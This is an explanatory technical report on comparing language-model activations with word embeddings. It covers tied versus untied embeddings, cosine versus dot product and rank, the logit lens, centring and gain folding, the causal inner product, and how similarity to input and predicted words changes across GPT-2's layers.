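# Comparing model activations with word embeddings: when similarity shows what a model represents

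## Activations, embeddings and the claims a similarity score is used to support

A language model receives a passage cut into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. This report covers transformers, the dominant design for language models. For each token in the passage, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. Every layer of the network revises this vector. The vector at one token position after one layer is an *activation*. Training determines these numbers, so nobody knows in advance what a given activation stands for.

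However, the model also stores a labelled vector, called an *embedding*, for each token in its vocabulary, and anyone with access to the model's weights can look these up. Unlabelled activations can then be compared with these embeddings. If an activation halfway through the network points in almost the same direction as the embedding for "Japan", the model may be representing Japan at that point. The comparison takes little compute, but it is easy to read too much into a high score, because it can arise in several ways and people use it to support claims of very different strength. Telling those claims apart takes some knowledge of where both kinds of vector come from.

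### From a token to a prediction

The model first looks up each incoming token in a matrix $W_E$, which has one row per vocabulary token. That row is the token's *input embedding*. In the largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, $W_E$ has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the passage. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern models typically skip this addition and bring position in later, inside the attention calculation. In those models, the vector that enters the first layer is exactly the token's row of $W_E$.

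Each layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the passage, and its feed-forward part (the MLP) transforms each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_k + m_k\right)$$

Here $e$ is the input embedding (plus the position vector, in GPT-2), $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the attention and MLP updates of layer $k$, and $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After 20 layers an activation is the sum of 41 vectors, including the original input embedding, which stays in the sum unless some layer adds an update that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their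 input weights, which suggests that these neurons may do this.

After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a prediction. It first applies a *final normalization*, which brings every activation to a common size. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, write in this form (with $g$ here for their weight vector):

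$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}} \odot g$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant (such as one millionth) that prevents division by zero, and $g$ holds one learned weight per entry. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $g$ stretches some entries and shrinks others. GPT-2 uses an older variant, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling.

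The model then multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W_U$, which again has one row per vocabulary token. The row $u_w$ is the *output embedding* of token $w$. The token's score, or *logit*, is the dot product $u_w \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L)$, where $h_L$ is the last activation. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

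$W_U$ does not undo $W_E$, although people often call it the "unembedding". Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the input embedding goes straight to $W_U$. The best such a model can do is guess the next token from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Every full-sized transformer has the same direct path, because $e$ is one of the terms in the sum. So the product of the two matrices tends to link a word to its likely successors, and there is no reason to expect it to link a word to itself.

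### One matrix or two

GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both the lookup and the scores, an arrangement called *tied* embeddings. In the notation of *onóna* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026), with a shared table $E$, the lookup is $e = E_x$ for token $x$, and the scores are $z = Eh$. Tying saves a whole matrix of vocabulary size times vector length, about 80 million numbers in the largest GPT-2. The saving is proportionally larger in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the embedding matrices make up over 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

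Small models therefore still tend to tie their input and output embeddings, and larger ones mostly don't. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists shared embeddings for Alibaba's dense models of up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones from 8 billion upward. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports a similar split for Mistral's models, with the 3-billion-parameter model tied and the 8- and 14-billion ones untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied and DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2 as untied. Liu and colleagues audited 291 open-weight model repositories and found separate matrices in 190 and a shared one in 101.

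Whether a model ties its input and output embeddings is the most important fact to check before comparing activations with "the word embedding of Japan", because an untied model has two such vectors and they have almost nothing in common. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the input and output embeddings of the same token in the untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model. The average was 0.012, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Fitting the best linear map from one set of vectors to the other raised it only to 0.574. An activation can therefore closely match one of the two vectors and be perpendicular to the other.

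The input and output matrices diverge because they learn from different signals. A token's input row receives a training signal only when the token occurs in the text, while its output row receives one at every step because the softmax compares all tokens. Liu and colleagues found that if a token never occurs in training, weight decay repeatedly multiplies its input row by a number slightly below one until the row is practically zero. Of the 190 untied repositories, 67 contained such rows for tokens that ordinary text can produce. The shrinkage doesn't change a row's direction, so the row still points where its random starting values pointed. Because cosine similarity ignores length, it still gives these rows normal-looking scores.

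In tied models the same matrix serves as both input and output embeddings, and it seems to resemble output embeddings more. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B. After linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output embeddings and 0.525 with its input embeddings. They attribute this to early training, when the signal from the output layer is much stronger than the signal from the input layer. If the same holds for GPT-2, which they did not test, then a comparison with its "input embeddings" is mostly a comparison with output vectors.

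### Dot product, cosine similarity and rank

The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It increases as the vectors' directions get closer, but it also depends on their lengths. *Cosine similarity* removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths, which gives a number from -1 to 1. A word's *rank* is its position in the vocabulary sorted from highest score to lowest, starting at 1.

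Take an invented model with two dimensions and four words, and the activation $h = (3, 4)$, whose length is 5:

| Word | Vector | Length | Dot product with h | Cosine with h | Rank by dot product | Rank by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (6, 0) | 6.00 | 18 | 0.60 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 11 | 0.98 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 10 | 0.89 | 3 | 2 |
| Paris | (-1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.14 | 4 | 4 |

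The word "the" ranks first by dot product only because its vector is long. By cosine it ranks third, and "dog" ranks first. The activation is the same in both columns, so anyone who reports that an activation is "closest to" some word also has to report which score they used. A raw value means little without the rest of the list, since "cat" has a seemingly high score of 0.89 but does not rank first on either measure.

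The length of the activation $h$ does not affect any of these ranks, because doubling $h$ doubles every dot product and leaves every cosine unchanged.

### The two basic comparisons

The plainest comparison takes the cosine similarity between an activation and each input embedding $e_w$:

$$s_E(w) = \frac{e_w \cdot h_\ell}{\lVert e_w\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

The other one is the *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It takes the last step of the model's own computation and applies it early:

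$$s_U(w) = u_w \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

In effect, the logit lens skips the remaining layers and shows what the model would predict if it stopped at the current layer. Nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and found sensible guesses at the next word well before the final layer.

The two formulas look like different kinds of thing, but a little algebra brings them together. Put the RMSNorm formula into the logit lens, ignore the tiny $\varepsilon$, and write $v_w$ for the output embedding after its entries have absorbed the learned weights, $v_w = g \odot u_w$. Then

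$$s_U(w) \approx \sqrt{d}\;\lVert v_w\rVert\,\cos(v_w, h_\ell)$$

So the logit lens is also a cosine comparison with a list of word vectors, but it uses a different list, the output embeddings, and gives longer vectors more weight. With the four vectors above as output embeddings and all the weights in $g$ set to 1, the logit lens scores are 5.09 for "the", 3.11 for "dog", 2.83 for "cat" and 0.28 for "Paris". The softmax turns these into roughly 80, 11, 8 and 1 percent.

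Some authors write the logit lens without the normalization, as the product of $W_U$ and $h_\ell$. Leaving out the division by the activation's size doesn't change the ranking of the words, but leaving out $g$ can, unless $g$ has already been multiplied into $W_U$.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes both comparisons as instances of one method, which scores an activation against a fixed list of labelled reference vectors and returns the labels with the highest scores. The paper also points out two limitations of this method. The list contains only single vocabulary tokens, so a word that the model splits into pieces has no vector of its own. The list also stays the same at every layer, while the activations change.

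Nostalgebraist also asked why a fixed list should work in the middle of the network. A network could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer. It would lose no information, but the logit lens would return gibberish. Real transformers are less likely to do this for two reasons. Their layers add to the existing vector, so they keep the old coordinates by default. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also favours many small changes spread over the layers instead of a few drastic ones. These are reasons to expect some continuity, but they don't guarantee it, so later methods such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens first translate an activation into the final layer's coordinates.

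### Three claims behind one score

Suppose a researcher gives a model the text "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is the", and the model continues with "yen". At the last position in some middle layer, "Japan" ranks first in the whole vocabulary, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researcher might say that the model was thinking of Japan, which could mean any of the following.

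1. Readability: information about the word can be read from the activation. Support for this would be that, over many prompts, the score picks out the right word far more often than control words, meaning words of similar frequency and vector length that have no business being there.
2. Disposition: the activation makes the model more likely to output the word. Support would be that adding more of the word's direction to activations, in many unrelated contexts, raises the probability that the model writes the word.
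3. Use: the model uses the word's meaning in its computation. Support would be that swapping the "Japan" part of the activation for a "Mexico" part changes the answer from "yen" to "peso", while equally large changes with control words do not.

An activation can match a word's embedding exactly without the model being about to write that word. In a model without added position vectors, the activation at the token "Tokyo" before the first layer is the input embedding of "Tokyo". By construction, the cosine similarity is 1 and the word is perfectly readable from the activation, whatever the model writes next.

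A model can just as easily be disposed to write a word without using any information about what the word refers to. The direct path from input to output embeddings can raise the score of "Obama" at the token "Barack" before any layer has computed anything, so information about Obama, such as that he was a president, has played no part. After the last layer, the logit lens is identical to the model's actual prediction, so the top-ranked word, which is very often "the", is by definition one the model is disposed to write.

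In the middle layers, the logit lens only partly measures the model's disposition to output a word. The final activation equals $h_\ell$ plus all later updates, so (treating the final rescaling as fixed) a word's final score is the sum of a direct contribution from $h_\ell$ and a contribution from those updates. The logit lens captures the direct contribution but misses what later layers do in response to $h_\ell$, which may amplify or suppress the word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) also distinguishes a general disposition to output a word from the particular role the word's representation plays in one context. Because a single prompt mixes the two, the paper averages over a thousand prompts to isolate the general disposition.

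Most of the trouble comes from assuming that a model uses whatever information can be read from its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where they discuss probes, the small classifiers trained to detect some property in a model's activations. A probe can find information left over from earlier processing even if no later layer uses it. The researchers therefore treat a successful probe as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence that the model relies on that information. The same warning applies to both basic comparisons, which Krojer and colleagues describe as probes that take their weights from the model instead of learning them from labelled examples. An untrained probe has the advantage that it can't learn to work out the answer itself, but its success still doesn't show that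 later layers use what it finds.

Low scores are weak evidence too. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows only some of what is in an activation. A model may represent and use the idea of Japan in a form that resembles no single token's vector. Interventions can also miss an idea the model uses. If removing the "Japan" direction leaves the answer "yen" unchanged, the model may still depend on the idea, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy elsewhere in the network can serve the same function.

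## Choosing the word vectors and the similarity score

Comparing an activation with the word "Japan" requires choosing which of the word's vectors to use and how to score the match. Either choice can change which word scores highest. Some common combinations of vector and score also depend on numbers that don't affect what the model does, so two models that behave identically can get different scores.

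### Input or output embeddings

A match with an input embedding suggests that the activation resembles the word as read, while a match with an output embedding suggests that the model is about to write the word. In the prompt about the country whose capital is Tokyo, a researcher would use input embeddings to check whether "Tokyo" is still recognisable at its own position, and output embeddings to check whether the model is about to write "yen" at the last position. "Japan" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so neither kind is obviously right for it, and it makes sense to try both.

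Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, faced this choice with models that accept images. Such a model cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, which enters the language model where a word's input embedding would normally go. The researchers wanted to know what these vectors contain before the language model processes them. They argue that output embeddings can't show this, because a match could come from meaning the language model added. So they compared the vectors with input embeddings by cosine similarity and checked whether the five closest tokens included the name of an object in the picture. In the shallow and middle layers of several models, this method found the right name more often than the logit lens did.

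Krojer and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with GPT-5 judging whether any of the five closest words fitted the image patch. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers they studied, 32% of the image vectors had a fitting word when compared with input embeddings and 24% when compared with output embeddings. Models differed widely, with input embeddings giving 34 to 62% in those built on OLMo and under 20% in those built on Qwen2. The share rose to 68% when the researchers compared the image vectors with activations of words in whole sentences, so a low share with embeddings doesn't mean the vectors are empty.

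A tied model uses the same row for a word as input and as output, so a match doesn't show whether the model has read the word or is about to write it. The logit lens at the token "Tokyo" before the first layer compares the row for "Tokyo" with itself, and so tends to return "Tokyo", as if the model were about to repeat it. Tying also makes the direct path from input to output symmetric. Apart from the rescaling in the final normalization, "Barack" raises the score of "Obama" as much as "Obama" raises the score of "Barack", although in English "Obama" follows "Barack" far more often than the reverse.

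Tied embeddings also tend to have higher cosine similarities. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings in dozens of open models and found two groups. In one group, where nearly all models tie their embeddings, the average pair typically scored between 0.1 and 0.9. In the other, where most models don't, the average was close to zero. A cosine of 0.3 can therefore be unusually high in one model and below average for two unrelated words in another.

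### Cosine, dot product or rank

In the invented model with two dimensions and four words, "the" came first by dot product because its vector is long, while "dog" came first by cosine. The kind of embedding mostly determines which result to believe.

With output embeddings, the dot product is the better choice because the model computes it. If the activation came from the last layer, the invented model would most likely write "the", even though cosine similarity would rank "dog" first. Cosine ignores the length of a word's output embedding, but a longer embedding can make the model more likely to write that word.

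An untied model never multiplies an activation by the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary, so a comparison with input embeddings has no such computation to imitate. Length also matters less. Most current models normalize the input to each layer, so the first layer receives practically the same vector whether an embedding is long or short. The length mainly determines how quickly later updates outweigh the embedding. Cosine is the natural choice, but because it ignores length, tokens that the model never learned can rank as high as any others. Removing those tokens first, such as the ones with the near-zero rows that Liu and colleagues found, helps avoid this.

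Dividing by length doesn't remove every effect of word frequency. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) fitted a regression to 2,710 comparisons between words used with the same meaning. The cosine fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of a word's frequency, so a word a thousand times as common would score about 0.1 lower.

Cosine can also miss differences that affect the model's predictions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, gave three models sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as a river bank and a bank for money. In the late layers, the word's two activations became more alike by cosine just as the next-word predictions diverged most. When the researchers moved a late activation from one sentence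 into the other, the predictions shifted toward those for the sentence it came from. The remaining difference between the activations was small by cosine, but it evidently had a large effect once the output embeddings were applied.

Rank discards the scale of the scores. This makes it easy to explain and to compare between models whose raw scores differ, but it hides whether a word came first by a large or small margin. Rank also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Rank 50 is in the top 0.16% of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens and in the top 0.02% of Gemma 2's 256,000. Ranking words by cosine also keeps all the problems of cosine.

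### Adding the same vector to every word

The softmax responds only to differences between scores. Suppose someone takes a trained model and adds the same vector $c$ to every output embedding. The score of word $w$ becomes

$$(u_w + c)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(h) = u_w\cdot\mathrm{norm}(h) + c\cdot\mathrm{norm}(h)$$

The last term doesn't contain $w$. Every word's score moves by the same amount, so every probability stays the same, for any text whatsoever. The cosines do not stay the same. Here is the invented model again, with $h = (3, 4)$ and $c = (-3, 4)$:

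| Word | Vector before | Vector after | Dot product before | Dot product after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (6, 0) | (3, 4) | 18 | 25 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| dog | (1, 2) | (-2, 6) | 11 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| cat | (2, 1) | (-1, 5) | 10 | 17 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Paris | (-1, 1) | (-4, 5) | 1 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Every dot product rises by 7. The two versions of the model would always write the same text, yet "dog" has dropped from first to third by cosine and "the" has become a perfect match. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude more generally that if a quantity changes when someone rewrites the parameters without changing what the model computes, it is a property of the parameterization rather than the model's function.

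Raw dot products have a milder form of this problem. The shift adds 7 to the score at the activation (3, 4) but subtracts 24 at (4, -3). So a rise in the raw logit of "Japan" from one layer to the next may mean nothing. Probabilities and differences between two words' scores are safe to compare across activations.

*Centring* corrects the problem with cosine by subtracting the average vector of a stated set, here usually the output embeddings of the whole vocabulary, from each word's vector. Every word's vector and the average both contain $c$, so it cancels. The choice of set matters because subtracting the average of all country names, for example, would remove what countries have in common and leave only what distinguishes Japan from Mexico. Centring changes the scores a great deal in models with a large average vector, such as GPT-Neo.

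In a tied model without added position vectors, adding $c$ to every embedding would also change the input to the first layer, and therefore the model's behavior. GPT-2 is tied but adds a position vector to each word embedding, so subtracting $c$ from every position vector would leave their sum unchanged. The argument therefore applies to GPT-2 and to the output embeddings of untied models.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular model with its own vectors, and that the cosines are facts about that model. But the result then concerns a single training run. To make a more general claim, a researcher has to train the model again and show that they get the same result.

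### Folding in the normalization gain

The learned weights $g$ in the final normalization, also called the *gain*, make raw cosines arbitrary in a second way. Doubling the first entry of $g$ and halving the first entry of every output embedding would leave every score the same, but it would change the cosines of the raw output embeddings, because they depend on how training happened to divide the scale between $g$ and $W_U$.

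The solution is to multiply the gain into the word vectors, using $v_w = g \odot u_w$ throughout. This product doesn't change when one factor is doubled and the other is halved. Including the gain can also change which word scores highest. If the invented model had the gain (2, 0.5), "dog" would become (2, 1) and "cat" would become (4, 0.5). Their dot products with $h$ would be 10 and 14, so the model would score "cat" higher, although the raw output embeddings give "dog" 11 and "cat" 10.

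The gain belongs with the word vectors, even though the model multiplies the activation by it. The choice doesn't affect dot products, but it changes cosines, and a cosine computed with the gain on the activation still depends on the arbitrary split. A tied model therefore still has two reference vectors for each word, the plain row $e_w$ for the word as read and $g \odot e_w$ for the word as written.

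GPT-2's LayerNorm needs two more steps. It subtracts the average entry from the activation, so one should also subtract from each $v_w$ the average of its own entries. It then adds a learned vector $b$, which raises or lowers word $w$'s score by a fixed amount, $u_w \cdot b$. This amount should count in a prediction but not in the similarity score, because it doesn't depend on the activation. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, reports that GPT-2 has a bias for or against every token, most positive for words like "the" and most negative for odd tokens like "SolidGoldMagikarp". Tokens at both extremes often turned up as the closest matches, and McCormick filtered those results out.

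### Is cosine similarity meaningless?

The best-known criticism of cosine similarity comes from a study of recommendation models, *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024). It examines linear models that learn a vector for each user and each item, then use the dot product to predict which items a user will want. One common training objective allows any coordinate to be stretched in the user vectors and shrunk by the same factor in the item vectors, which leaves every prediction unchanged. This rescaling can change the cosines between items almost arbitrarily. In a special case with an exact solution, one choice of scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero, while another gives quite different similarities with the same predictions.

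They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that three reasonable rescalings of the vectors gave very different similarities between items. A second training objective penalizes the two sets of vectors separately, much as weight decay does, and its solution is unique up to rotation. They leave open whether that solution gives the best similarities.

Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. A transformer has the same freedom to rescale single coordinates in its normalization gain, and folding the gain into the output embeddings removes it. In the residual stream, stretching single coordinates would change what the model computes, because RMSNorm divides by the length of the activation. Rotating the whole stream and the weights together leaves both the computation and the cosines unchanged. After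 folding and centring, the cosine between an activation and an output embedding is therefore well defined in a model with RMSNorm, though it may not track meaning.

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the training is at fault. If the training forces all vectors to length one, the rescaling is no longer possible and cosines have a clear meaning. Bouhsine concedes that normalizing the vectors afterwards doesn't help. Ordinary language models learn from dot products, so this defence mostly doesn't apply to them.

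### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a more principled measure. They start from the last vector $\lambda$, which the model multiplies by the output embeddings $u_w$. Replacing each $u_w$ with $A u_w + c$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all probabilities unchanged, for any invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $c$. Since the training loss depends only on the probabilities, there is no obvious reason for ordinary angles between output embeddings to be meaningful.

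A *causal inner product* is any generalized dot product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely without the other. For example, language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable.

To find one, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any separable concept. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the options without fixing a single answer, because one free number per dimension remains. The researchers have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to one, which gives

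$$\langle x, y\rangle_C = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} y$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings over the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which uses the same measure to compare languages, gives an equivalent recipe: multiply each vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, an operation called *whitening*, and take ordinary dot products.

The formula compares words with words. Applying the same change of coordinates to an activation and a word gives, after some algebra,

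$$\cos_C(w, h) = \frac{z_w(h)}{m_w}, \qquad m_w = \sqrt{(v_w - \bar v)^\top\,\Sigma_v^{-1}\,(v_w - \bar v)}$$

Here $\bar v$ and $\Sigma_v$ are the mean and covariance of the folded vectors $v_w$, and $z_w(h)$ is the number of standard deviations by which the word's dot product with $h$ exceeds the vocabulary average. So a word scores high if its logit is unusually high and its own vector is not an outlier. Neither the constant shift nor how the gain is split affects this score. But Park and colleagues developed the theory only for the last vector, so using it on earlier layers is an extrapolation.

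The researchers tested the measure on Llama 2 with 27 concepts, each defined by word pairs such as "actor" and "actress". Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under this measure. Ordinary dot products also did "somewhat" well, which surprised the researchers, but they failed in Gemma-2B, which ties its embeddings. Adding the male-to-female direction to the last vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the top prediction and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five, while barely affecting capitalization. This intervention is weaker support than it seems, because all scores at the last vector are dot products, so its effects follow by algebra from the inner products the researchers had already measured.

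The main objection came from Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Whitening spreads vectors out as evenly as it can, and random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Golechha and colleagues also objected to a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts, and ran its code on categories filled with random objects and on an untrained output matrix. Both produced the same perpendicular pattern, as did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions.

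Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) later tested whether the particular directions in $\Sigma$ matter. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, they used whitening to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models, then repeated this with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances in random directions. Whitening with the real matrix beat alignment without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with the fake one did so in 51.0%, so the real directions gave no advantage.

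The same study found that differences between the output embeddings of paired words lay mostly in directions where the vocabulary's embeddings vary a lot, while the corresponding differences between activations lay in directions where they vary little. This fits Park and colleagues' theory rather well, because their rule for turning a word direction into an activation direction divides by the variance. An activation may therefore represent a concept along a direction well away from the matching word vectors.

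On this evidence, a near-zero causal inner product is barely informative, because nearly every comparison produces one. The measure is still useful for checking a high score. If "Japan" ranks first by both folded, centred cosine and $\cos_C$, the result at least doesn't depend on which of the two geometries we use, a choice that the model's predictions don't determine.

### Words of several tokens and several spellings

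All of this requires the word to have a single vector. In Llama 2, "princess" doesn't, because the tokenizer splits it into "prin" and "cess". Park and colleagues dropped such words, which left as few as four word pairs for some concepts. Golechha and colleagues point out that the restriction excludes concepts such as sycophancy that no pair of single tokens can express.

If the tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", the output embedding of "prin" can stand in for the whole word, because the model has to produce that piece first. The probability of "prin" is an upper limit on the probability of "princess", since other words may begin the same way. Input embeddings have no good equivalent. The model never uses the average of the vectors for "prin" and "cess", so a low similarity to that average is weak evidence that an activation doesn't represent "princess". Comparing with activations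 recorded for the whole word in real sentences avoids this problem.

Word pieces also cause false matches. In Llama 2, the token for the French word "est" also begins "estuary" and "estrogen". Park and colleagues found no way to handle this and accepted it as noise.

Common words have the opposite problem, which is too many vectors. Guha found that variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" form tight clusters, and that some tokens are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others. When McCormick looked up the tokens closest to one attention head's vector for "home" in GPT-2, six of the top ten were forms of "home". Some forms appeared twice because the vocabulary has separate tokens with and without a leading space. A researcher who tracks only one spelling can see it at rank 6 and miss that the five tokens above it are variants of the same word.

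Listing the variants in advance and taking the best rank among them, or adding up their probabilities, is better. Control words then need the same number of variants, because having more variants raises the chance that one ranks high by luck. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a random token has a 0.02% chance of ranking in the top ten, but the chance that at least one of five independent random tokens does is about 0.1%.

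For an untied model, folded output embeddings are a reasonable default. If the question is about what the model has read, it makes sense to add a second run with input embeddings.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Fit questions about words as read; no arbitrary shift in untied models without position vectors | Split words have no usable vector; success varies a lot between models |
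| Output embeddings | Fit questions about words the model may write | Need folding, and centring if the score is cosine |
| Dot product | Matches the model's own scoring of next words | Favours long vectors; raw values don't compare across activations |
| Cosine | Ignores vector length, which suits input embeddings | Lets untrained tokens compete; arbitrary for raw output embeddings |
| Rank | Easy to read; ignores the scale of the scores | Hides the margin; depends on vocabulary size |
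| Causal inner product | Unaffected by shift and gain | Makes almost everything look unrelated; theory covers only the last vector |

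## How similarity changes from the first layer to the last

After choosing a word vector and a similarity score, researchers usually compute the score at every layer and plot it. They most often plot similarity to the word at the current position and to the word the model will predict next. On ordinary text, similarity to the current word starts high and falls, often steeply after the first layer. Similarity to the predicted word stays low for roughly half the network and then rises until the end.

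An activation's similarity to the input word's embedding can fall because later layers cancel the embedding, because they add so much else that the embedding becomes a small part of the total, or because they re-encode the word in a form that the embedding doesn't match. These explanations differ a lot in what information about the word the model can still use, and the similarity curve alone isn't enough to tell them apart. A fall in similarity therefore doesn't establish that the model has discarded the word and replaced it with a prediction.

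### The 2020 observations on GPT-2

When nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to every layer of GPT-2, the early layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Later layers refined these guesses. For a passage containing the word "autoregressive", which GPT-2 splits after "aut", one early guess at the rest was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top.

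Nostalgebraist's plots for GPT-2 showed one abrupt jump after the first layer, then smooth progress toward the prediction. Almost none of the lens's output resembled the input, although nostalgebraist had expected a gradual flip from input to output somewhere in the middle. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so if the input had faded slowly, the lens should have returned the current word for several layers.

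Part of that jump came from the choice of measure. *interpreting GPT* used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a probability distribution $Q$ differs from another distribution $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, so the divergence isn't a distance. The original plots used the final prediction as $P$ and each layer's prediction as $Q$. Before the first layer, the lens gives nearly all the probability to the input word and almost none to the words the model finally predicts. This makes the logarithms very large, and the values went far above 30, where the colour scale ended.

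After a reader pointed this out, nostalgebraist added plots with the input distribution as $P$. That distribution puts nearly all its probability on the input word $x$, so the formula reduces to about $-\log Q(x)$. A layer that gives the input word a probability of one in a thousand then scores only about 7. The jump after the first layer was still present in the new plots, but it was far smaller.

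The ranks also looked less dramatic, since input words often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, while a random word would average 25,000. The ranks depended on context, and three commas in the same passage had very different curves. In a text that used the word "plasma" twice, the first "plasma" kept a very high rank at its own position. Just before the second, the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top only in the last few layers. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them, but admitted that this doesn't explain why the "G" and "PT" of "GPT" were poorly preserved.

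### What the first layer does to a word

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, confirmed the early jump without using KL divergence. They recorded activations for 128,000 tokens at every layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, then fitted linear maps from each layer back to the input embeddings and forward to the final activations. They used the amount of rotation in each map to measure how far a layer's activations are from the input and from the output. The first layer rotated the activations sharply away from the input and toward the final prediction.

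The same study suggests that this happens because the first layer's MLP looks up what usually follows the current word. The researchers searched each model for a small set of weights that could predict the next word from the current word alone, as in "Obama" after "Barack", with nearly all other weights set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to produce predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with real two-word statistics. More of these weights were in the first MLP than anywhere else, and removing the whole set badly damaged the full model. The first MLP's output for "Barack" therefore still depends on that word but doesn't have to resemble its embedding.

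Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reached a compatible conclusion by deleting layers. Deleting any one middle layer did little damage to GPT-2 and Pythia models, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. They describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding. The activation after the first layer may therefore be a better reference vector for an input word than the word's row in $W_E$.

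### Falling cosine without any erasure

Suppose that every update after the lookup is perpendicular to the word's input embedding $e$. Write the activation as $h_\ell = e + r_\ell$, where $r_\ell$ is the sum of all updates so far and $e \cdot r_\ell = 0$. Then

$$\cos(e, h_\ell) = \frac{e\cdot(e + r_\ell)}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert} = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert} = \frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

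The embedding is still in the sum at full length. The cosine falls only because the activation gets longer, which we can call *dilution*.

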